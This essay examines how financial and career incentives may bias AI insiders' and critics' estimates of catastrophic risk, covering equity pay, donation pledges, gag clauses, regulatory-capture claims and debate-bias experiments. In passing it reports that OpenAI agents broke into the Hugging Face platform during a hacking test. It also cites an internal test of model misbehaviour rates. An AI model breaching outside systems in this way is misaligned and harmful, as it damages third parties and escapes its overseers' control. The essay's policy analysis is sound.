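In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed that AI companies use cash instead of equity to pay the employees who judge whether new models are safe to build and release. Nearly all of these employees received a substantial part of their pay in shares that would probably lose value if their employer stopped releasing models, so they stood to lose huge sums by warning that a model was unsafe. Scholl suspected that advanced AI would be hard to control, but he thought that even if it was easy, survival might require getting basic things like this right.

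One objection is that evaluators who own shares are more convincing when they raise the alarm. Their colleagues can see that the warning costs the evaluators money too, and may respect it more because it comes from one of their own. The person who raised this objection with Scholl did not find it decisive and favoured cash pay. Scholl replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, ideally under rules set in advance, and that if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management is broken.

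The objection is correct about warnings but doesn't account for silence. As the table in the first section shows, a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests is stronger evidence than a neutral expert's warning, but the same speaker's silence is much weaker evidence of safety than a neutral expert's silence. Most safety evaluations end with a release, so a company relies on its evaluators' silence far more often than on their warnings.

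Another objection was cost. A participant in the discussion guessed that a middle-ranking engineer at a large lab earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take an extra $600 million in cash a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. The objection is even weaker now, at least for Anthropic, which had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Paying a hundred evaluators $1 million each per year would use less than a thousandth of that annually.

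Matching what equity turned out to be worth would be much harder. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average once they vest, according to a New York Times analysis reported in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. An evaluator who had chosen cash would have missed nearly all of this. Few people would take the job on such terms unless they cared little about money or expected the shares to fall, so a company might struggle to recruit enough experts.

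Paying evaluators in cash also doesn't change their superiors' interests. Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns a stake worth more than $20 billion, and together they control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The company has tried something like Scholl's remedy for its board by having a trust with no financial stake in the company elect four of the seven directors. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees who have pledged more shares to charity get more votes on such matters, and almost nothing else affects how many votes they get.

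### Donations that depend on the share price

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, publicly discussed his conflict of interest when he moved to Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity, given that his conclusions might suggest that further training was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that holding equity created a real conflict of interest. He said it could bias what people believe about safety and tempt them to do what was good for a shareholder even when it was bad for the world. But the equity was worth enough that he did not want to turn it down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also valued security, the freedom to choose or fund his later work, and being able to help his family. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, keep his finances comfortable enough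 that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He noted that refusing equity would not remove every such bias, because people may also avoid making trouble to protect a cash salary.

Giving the money away does not remove the conflict either. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares. According to Mint, staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later recruits can pledge a quarter and are matched one for one. If an early employee with $40 million in vested shares pledges half, she keeps $20 million and her charities receive $80 million. If the share price then falls by 10%, she loses $2 million and her charities lose $8 million, so an altruist could have a stronger reason than a selfish colleague to want the price to stay high.

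Another Anthropic employee in the discussion had pledged half of his shares. He said that refusing his equity would barely change his incentives, because his colleagues planned to give vastly larger sums to similar causes, which already gave him nearly as much reason to want the company to succeed. He did not remember ever thinking about his own shares when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly. Someone replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it, and said that his social circle and his stable, prestigious job biased him much more than his shares did.

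His argument against Scholl's remedy is good, but it implies a larger conflict of interest. *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's matching donations at about $53 billion. Much of the money will probably go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. A 10% fall in the share price would cut these donations by $7.6 billion, about four times what all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. Safety researchers who have never worked for Anthropic may therefore come to depend on its success.

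### Pressure on what staff say

OpenAI once used equity to influence speech directly. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then removed the terms from its exit documents and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

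The threat applied to the people most likely to have something alarming to say. It gave them no reason to think AI was safer, but it could have meant that the public heard fewer high estimates of the risk. Anyone who formed an impression of OpenAI from its former staff before 2024 was relying on a group in which some people had promised not to criticize the company.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns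 with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

More recent disputes concern research that companies delay or never publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish work on generative AI, with a six-month wait for some papers, and that researchers thought it would be hard to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their competitors. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy and that this had contributed to two departures. OpenAI said that it had expanded its economic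 research, and an executive told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. These disputes were mostly about competition and jobs, but a company that is sensitive about such findings has at least as much reason to be sensitive about findings on extinction risk.

Anthropic's prospectus is a more direct test, because the company had to describe the danger to the investors it wanted money from. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks take up 93 of the 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet thezvi found that existential risk got only a brief mention, and thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions can be right, since most of the 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as lawsuits and hackers. A prospectus is also poor evidence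 of anyone's beliefs, because lawyers want risks listed to protect the company if shareholders sue later, while bankers don't want to dwell on risks that may put buyers off.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The later six-week delay is consistent with this promise, though thezvi had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the whole industry did.

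### Researchers outside the companies

Many capabilities researchers work in universities and have never owned shares in a frontier lab, but industry pays for some of their research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had.

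These counts show how many academics have a possible conflict of interest, but not whether it affects them. The two researchers did not compare the risk estimates of professors with and without industry money. Their figures also predate the chatbot boom and leave out everyone whose funding the researchers could not trace. Industry support could reward silence about harms, or it could go to people who already think the technology is useful and safe enough to build. Because companies can choose whose work to fund, they don't need to ask for a particular opinion, and a professor may not notice any pressure.

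Academics had a reason to avoid the subject even without this money, because for a long time talk of extinction could make a researcher look foolish. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A doctoral student who heard this from such a prominent researcher would have hesitated to raise the subject in a job interview. The stigma weakened in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Public statements made before then may understate how worried researchers were. Anonymous surveys should be less affected, though people seldom think hard about a question their colleagues consider silly.

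Researchers also want to believe that their life's work has been good. Someone who has spent thirty years making machines learn, and has trained dozens of students to do the same, would find it painful to conclude that the result might kill everyone. Bengio has suggested that he overlooked the danger for years partly because he wanted to feel good about his research. He did change his mind, so this motive can be overcome. It can be just as strong in someone who owns no shares, and its counterpart among safety researchers is the need to justify a sacrifice.

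Low estimates in universities may still come from unfamiliarity with the arguments for catastrophe rather than from rewards. In Field's survey, the experts who knew least about those arguments were also the least worried about catastrophe. Someone who builds image classifiers all day may never have read the arguments.

### The downward pull inside the safety field

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who is worried about AI, argued in 2025 that safety researchers and their funders have some of the same conflicts of interest as company staff. Many of them work or used to work at AI companies and could profit if AI advances faster. Dickens looked briefly at the people who award safety grants and reported financial ties to AI companies at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the smaller Long-Term Future Fund.

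The main donors had such ties from the beginning. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later went to work for Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Protos lists the couple among the people who sold shares in a sale the company arranged in April 2026. These ties complicate the accusation that grants reward alarm, because a funder with a stake in Anthropic has a financial reason to dislike any conclusion that would lead to the company's closure. However, that gives the funder more reason to oppose a halt than to think the danger is small. Tallinn and Moskovitz have also paid for much of the research that makes the case for worry.

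Dickens described another conflict that has little to do with money. Many safety researchers were trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that the best way to make AI safe is to do more machine learning research. A pause in AI development could end that work. He asked whether the researchers in this group who oppose a pause do so for ethical reasons or because of their careers.

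A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that he knew many colleagues at the labs who sincerely wanted to reduce the risk of extinction. He said several had entered the field because the arguments convinced them, and some gave up credit for their work when they thought that would do more good. He added that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find it in plenty of other places. He accepted that the conflicts of interest seemed real, and thought it more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders. He also thought a pause was extremely unlikely, which is a reason to work on other things whether or not one enjoys them.

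Dickens's accusation differs from the usual one because the people he accuses may have high estimates. He had heard some of them say privately that they accepted a risk to humanity because faster AI might let them live forever. He thought this could make selfish sense for someone whose p(doom) was below about 25%. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, has openly expressed a milder view. He put the chance that AI turns out bad for humans overall, a broader category than extinction, at 15%, and still favoured faster development, partly so that his family and friends could benefit sooner. Sevilla did not need a low estimate to reach this position, which Dickens considers very hard to justify.

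### The estimate or the conclusion

Someone who builds powerful AI and wants to feel at ease about it can believe either that the danger is tiny or that it is large but her own company makes it smaller. Staff at labs founded in the name of safety often give the second justification, which is compatible with any estimate of the risk. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 19% with her company in the race and 20% without it. On those figures she should stay, and she should also stay if they were 59% and 60%.

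The justification depends on a difference of one percentage point that nobody can measure. She might think that the company's safety research and political influence lower the risk by three points, and that the extra competition it creates raises it by two. If the research and influence actually lower the risk by only one point, her work makes catastrophe more likely. Motivated reasoning can distort her view of this difference far more easily than her 19% estimate, which she can at least compare with published arguments and other people's forecasts.

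She may be right. If careful people all refused to build advanced AI, less careful people would build it, and a leading company can show its rivals that a safety measure is affordable. But staff at several companies believe their own company would use its power better than whichever company would replace it, and these companies can't all be better than one another.

Hiring practices make low estimates even less necessary at some companies. According to Weinberg, Amodei told investors that Anthropic had turned down technically gifted people who did not fit its culture and looked for people "oriented toward the public benefit". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Long before Carlsmith joined, he published an estimate of more than 10% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. When he announced the move, he still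 gave technology like Anthropic's a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Equity does not seem to have pushed either man's stated estimate close to zero, though nobody knows what they would have said without it.

An OpenAI researcher guessed in an online discussion that most staff at the labs did not take their leaders' talk of extinction seriously. In his experience, many worried people refuse to join OpenAI, and others leave because they feel sidelined. He said most of the rest see it as just a job and have no strong beliefs about where the technology is going. If he is right, low estimates at OpenAI come largely from who joins and stays, and from lack of interest, and owning shares in the company need not have changed many employees' minds.

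Incentives probably lower risk estimates most among people who have no safety mission to justify their work, such as a professor with industry grants or an engineer at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger. They would find a high estimate hard to reconcile with their work. At a company that recruits people who are worried about AI, incentives more plausibly affect what staff conclude from their estimates, such as that their employer should keep competing, that a pause is unrealistic, and that the latest model is safe enough to release. A survey that asks only for p(doom) would miss this bias, since an engineer could answer 20% both before she joined and five years later, having approved every release in between.

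## The claim that AI companies profit from warnings of catastrophe

An employee with shares has a reason to play down the danger of AI only if talk of danger lowers their value. Many critics of the industry believe that such talk raises it, or helps the companies in some other way. If they are right, insiders' estimates of AI risk are probably too high.

The accusation spread in September 2026, after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave as reasons that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills (summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every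 frontier lab with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments to seek a wider agreement that would include authoritarian states. He did not ask for a halt, but thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support for government restraints on AI companies. Critics asked why rich men would want this for their own businesses, and gave three main answers: the warnings advertise the product, they distract from harm that AI already does, or they lead to rules that keep out competitors.

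### Danger as advertising

The technology critic Paris Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater harm is the damage AI companies do to the environment. A warning that AI could outwit all of humanity also implies that it could do useful work, such as processing insurance claims. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the American housing collapse of 2008, called the warnings "hype and puffery".

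The timing fits this theory. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion when its chief executive called for a slower pace.

A company that profited from alarm should be glad to have its staff join in. Palisade Research recently published interviews about extinction risk with current and former employees of AI companies. Most were former employees, because the companies discourage current ones from discussing the subject, according to thezvi in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He says the pressure is mainly cultural, but that staff sometimes can't get permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. He thinks this refutes the idea that the warnings are marketing. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because a company can profit from warnings it controls and still be hurt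 by what its staff say on their own. A chief executive who says that AI is powerful, dangerous and in careful hands is promoting his company, but Evan Hubinger wasn't promoting Anthropic when he wrote that it had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

Companies also have less frightening ways to show that AI is powerful. Amodei's essay begins with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is at least as impressive as a warning without being alarming. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month, it called the model its best-aligned yet. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that bad behaviour had fallen from 18.8% of outcomes to 3.4% in one internal test. OpenAI evidently thinks that customers want software that follows instructions. Advertising might therefore give executives a reason to describe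 a danger that their company can manage, but little reason to say that their product has a 10% chance of killing its customers.

### Extinction as a distraction

Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that, whatever tech executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. An essay in Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, making a similar point about regulation. He thinks that if governments write rules for "a future fantasy", they will give up on governing the technology they have.

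Amodei's essay gives this argument some support. He starts by listing the risks of losing control of AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He leaves out the power and water that data centres consume and the use of other people's work without permission, which are problems the companies might have to pay to fix. However, his list is broader than Lennard's argument would suggest, and many of the industry's critics also worry about the economic harm.

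The distraction argument also assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, but in September fear of extinction may have made people pay more attention to AI in general. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI had grown as much in one week as in the whole year before. In his polling, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% thought widespread job losses within five to ten years were at least somewhat likely. These figures don't show whether people thought any less about data centres.

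Even if Lennard is right, her argument gives us little evidence about bias in risk estimates, because a warning can distract the public just as well whether the speaker privately puts the risk at 1% or 50%.

### Fear as a barrier to rivals

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to regulate it in ways that serve the industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to do this and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

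Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs don't depend on a company's size. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $50 million a year. A company with annual sales of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of that on compliance, while a start-up with annual sales of $20 million could not afford to comply.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies this reasoning to the September essay. It also objects to the evaluators Amodei favours. One is METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack and, the magazine says, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Another is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest than METR, since few firms would risk losing such a client by writing a harsh report.

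Amodei wants regulation to cover "all US frontier AI companies". That would spare a start-up that builds on other companies' models, but not one that tries to train a model as good as theirs.

The proposals that would do the most harm to competitors are about China. Amodei supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to chips. Anthropic and OpenAI both face growing competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of which are Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models are only slightly more than four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun, director of the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told the site that many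 of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations mattered a great deal. These proposals are the best evidence for regulatory capture because they would do a lot of harm to competitors and little to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The industry's other lobbying fits the theory less well. AI companies have long asked Congress to override state laws on AI. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a draft bill of June 2026 that would override many state laws in exchange for a national version of the most ambitious ones. If the largest companies mainly wanted to burden start-ups, they should prefer fifty different sets of rules, because they can afford the lawyers and a start-up can't. They might still support a single national law if they expected to influence its contents.

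Anthropic's requests for regulation have varied. In 2023, Amodei asked the Senate for regulatory control over the development of AI models and a system of testing and auditing. In January 2026, he said regulation should start with a law requiring frontier labs to be open about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such a law would cost little to comply with and would exclude hardly any companies. Eight months later, he asked for limits on the pace of progress.

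A general slowdown might help Anthropic, which Karpf describes as currently winning the race, by keeping its competitors behind it. But Musk, whose company is further back, also supported the proposal. Critics can say that Anthropic wants to keep its lead and that Musk wants time to catch up. If either had refused to support it, critics could have said that the refusal was only about profit. Because self-interest could explain any answer, citing it doesn't help us much in judging the answers they gave.

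Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the companies want to cut their enormous spending on a race none of them can win. If that were their motive, each would refuse to slow down until the others did. Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and later delayed its next model. These modest steps count somewhat against this explanation.

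### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all these stories are clearly false. He says that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence on outside experts includes a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only from 2023, when he left Google and began to warn people.

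This is good evidence that people can come to fear AI without a corporate motive. It doesn't explain why companies talk about the danger as much as they do, or when they do. They could have a commercial reason to repeat accurate warnings, just as a burglar alarm firm might quote accurate crime figures every week to sell more alarms.

Alexander says that the leaders' early warnings were "the exact same" as today's. The evidence for this is mostly about Amodei and begins with a conversation on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to discuss its strategy. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, doesn't support Alexander's claim, because Amodei spent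 most of the meeting arguing for the less alarming side.

For example, Yudkowsky described an AI system that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Amodei replied that this would be a very strangely written AI. In the summary published by MIRI (2014), he and Steinhardt call this kind of failure implausible and think it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a system that only answers questions. Amodei also suggested that many potentially world-ending systems would first fail for ordinary reasons, such as misunderstanding how the world works, and so would never threaten anyone.

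He did agree, though, that an AI system could in principle be highly intelligent and care only about making paperclips. He thought a system would be dangerous if it considered people's reactions to it when making plans, so he proposed limiting how much it could remember and how often it could respond to human feedback. He expected some design of this kind to reduce the risk significantly.

The conversation shows that Amodei took the question seriously when he had no AI company to promote, but not that he was already as alarmed as he is now. His worry and his financial interest in AI grew over the same years. AI systems also improved enormously in that time, which could explain his growing worry equally well.

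The evidence from 2017 supports Alexander better. Amodei was then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still purely a non-profit. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) describes him as concerned about AI risk. In a podcast the same month, which Alexander quotes, Amodei talked about how to get AI organisations to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually work with an international body to prevent an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

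Hedley's proposal, made nine years earlier, closely resembles the second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan. Amodei therefore can't have invented the idea to help sell shares, and it had no obvious commercial appeal when Brockman first heard it.

However, a sincere belief can also be useful. Investors choose which founders to support and engineers choose which to work for, so founders whose sincere beliefs happen to attract money and talent tend to end up running the largest companies. This selection effect doesn't require anyone to lie. The Prospect essay suggests something closer to motivated reasoning. It argues that the industry has promoted the myth of geniuses with incomprehensible powers so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it.

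Amodei's more recent writing shows how hard it is to separate conviction from commercial interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of ending in disaster and says that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He says he has held this opinion since his early years in the field, and it is reasonable, but it is also the opinion that best suits a company whose selling point is that it builds AI carefully.

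### How people reacted to the warnings

The response to the warnings is one check on Alexander's claim that these plots would be stupid, and it was not what an advertiser would hope for. One poll that thezvi mentions found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and in another the heads of AI companies were less popular than politicians. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had arranged to see one member of Congress in Washington, but about six came and asked how much time was left and what to do.

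President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had therefore won support from neither of the governments his plan most needed, and he had given American voters a reason to want his industry restricted.

Investors' reactions are harder to interpret. Lennard, who suspects the companies' motives, acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days around the warnings. But two months later Anthropic's record share offering went ahead, at a higher price than the shares had in September. The warnings evidently didn't scare buyers away. They may have made the shares more attractive, or the shares might have sold for more without them. Nobody can tell which from the share price alone, because it also reflected Anthropic's sales, its competitors and the mood of the market.

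This evidence is more of a problem for the advertising theory than for the theory of regulatory capture, because a company that wants regulation might welcome a public that demands it. But the company can't choose which regulation it gets. Restrictions on Chinese chips would help Anthropic, while a ban on training larger models would stop the growth that its investors are paying for. When most of the public wants to slow or stop AI, frightening people further is a risky way to get the chip restrictions, because it could also lead to the ban. Companies do adopt bad strategies, though, so the risk doesn't prove that none of them has tried this one.

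### Executives who dismiss the danger

Some industry leaders have taken the opposite position, and they also have interests at stake. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible". In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

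| Executive | Position | How it could benefit his business | How it could hurt his business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down | Keeps rivals behind | Delays new models |
| Altman, OpenAI | Slow down | Restricts cheaper rivals | Delays new models |
| Musk, SpaceX | Slow down | Gives him time to catch up | Could leave him permanently behind |
| Huang, Nvidia | Dismisses the alarm | Protects chip sales, including to China | Gives up publicity, if fear sells |
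| Zuckerberg, Meta | Dismisses the alarm | Protects freedom to release open-weight models | Gives up publicity, if fear sells |
| LeCun, his own company | Dismisses the alarm | Reassures investors and regulators | Gives up publicity, if fear sells |

Executives who dismiss the danger mostly have an interest in doing so. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers trained fewer models, and a developer of open-weight models would have trouble complying with any rule that required it to keep control of them after release. Executives who warn of the danger have more evenly balanced reasons for and against doing so. Their statements are therefore somewhat more informative, but not by much, because we don't know how strong the reasons on either side are.

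LeCun's case also shows a limit of Alexander's argument about the past. LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he founded his company, so if early statements prove that Amodei is sincere, they prove the same about LeCun. One of them must still be badly wrong, so sincerity does not show that an estimate is accurate.

### Whether the incentive has a known direction

Whether a company benefits from a warning depends on who gives it and what it leads to. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain from fear of Chinese models, and Nvidia would lose. All three would lose from a ban on larger models. An executive who describes a serious but manageable danger may help his company, while an engineer who says that nobody has a plan probably harms it. There is good evidence for some of these individual effects, but not for their combined effect, so we don't know whether AI companies profit from alarm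 overall.

An employee's interest can also differ from her employer's. Even if Anthropic profits when Amodei warns the public, an engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% instead of 2% in an anonymous survey doesn't raise the share price. The company's incentive could still affect her answer indirectly, through what her managers say and whom they hire, but only by changing what she believes.

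If we don't know the direction of a bias, we can't correct for it by moving an estimate up or down. Suppose an insider puts the chance of extinction at 10%. If rewards for alarm have doubled her estimate, the corrected figure is 5%, and if penalties for alarm have halved it, the corrected figure is 20%. A listener who thinks these equally likely should be less confident in the 10% estimate, but has no good reason to move it far in either direction.

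Uncertainty about a speaker's incentive makes a warning less persuasive. In the invented example from the first section, a listener who starts at 10% goes up to 14% after a warning from someone paid to warn, and to 53% after one from someone penalized for warning. If he thinks before the warning that the speaker is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives 19%. This is closer to 14% than to 53% because people who are paid to warn do so more often, so a warning probably came from one of them. It is well below the 33% that a neutral expert's warning would justify, but still almost twice his initial 10%.

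## How much incentives shift judgment in experiments and other professions

To correct an estimate for an incentive, we need to know both the direction and the size of the shift it causes. Critics on every side assume the shift is large. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. To explain this whole gap, an incentive would have to make estimates about eight times as high.

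Psychologists and economists have randomly assigned people incentives to believe something and then measured what they came to believe. Random assignment removes selection effects. The incentives were smaller than a career in AI safety or shares in Anthropic, which no experiment can assign at random.

### Arguing a side chosen by lot

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same case file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other to play the defendant. Before negotiating a settlement, the students privately predicted what a judge would award. In an early experiment with 160 participants, the plaintiffs' average prediction was $14,527 higher than the defendants'.

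A later experiment with 94 participants varied when the students learned their roles. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards, although both groups had equal reason to want a good settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also reported that correcting the bias, for instance by having people list the weaknesses of their own case, led to more settlements. If the same is true of AI risk, someone who studied the arguments before she had a job to protect should be less biased than a colleague who first read them after taking the job.

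Students in a mock lawsuit have little experience of arguing, so competitive debaters make a better comparison with professionals. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where a random draw decides who argues for and against each motion. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and, just before the debate began, estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

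Debaters on the two sides gave average answers to the same questions that differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Debaters were also 5.9 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, an outcome unrelated to their own skill. The two sides had not differed before the draw.

Paying for accuracy did little to remove the bias. In the online competitions, a debater could win €5 for some answers and €50 for others. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this could have been chance. The debaters lost money by leaning towards their own side, so they were probably sincere. That would make this motivated reasoning rather than strategic reporting.

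Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly reduce the bias either. The gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points after the debate, and about 80% of it remained the next day. The gap was smaller among more experienced debaters (4.1 points, compared with 10.0 among the rest), but experience made no difference to confidence. The competitions' judges knew about the bias but slightly overestimated it, predicting a gap in factual beliefs of 10.5 points at the online events, where the actual gap was 7.8. Critics could easily overestimate AI researchers' bias in the same way.

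Laboratory studies usually find much larger effects. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the average effect in seven earlier studies was 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 for their debaters' factual beliefs. They suspect the earlier effects are larger because journals prefer striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics that leave more room for bias. A replication of the 94-person lawsuit experiment found an effect about half as large as the original.

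Some of the laboratory studies are closer to the situation of a paid expert. In one, people who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, so they seem to have believed their own advice. An experiment from 1959 suggests that a larger payment need not change beliefs more. Participants told someone else that a dull task was enjoyable, then rated the task themselves on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who received $1 rated it 1.8 points higher than people who had received nothing, while those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough reason to lie, whereas people who had lied for $1 needed to believe what they had said. This is weak evidence, with about 40 participants per comparison, but it fits the suspicion that a safety researcher who gave up a large salary may be harder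 to persuade than an engineer who is clearly motivated by money.

### Wishful thinking about shocks and losses

People may also believe something because the alternative is frightening. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) showed participants one of two patterns and paid them for identifying it correctly. One pattern could be followed by an electric shock or a loss of money, regardless of the participants' answers, so the only benefit of believing they had seen the harmless pattern was peace of mind.

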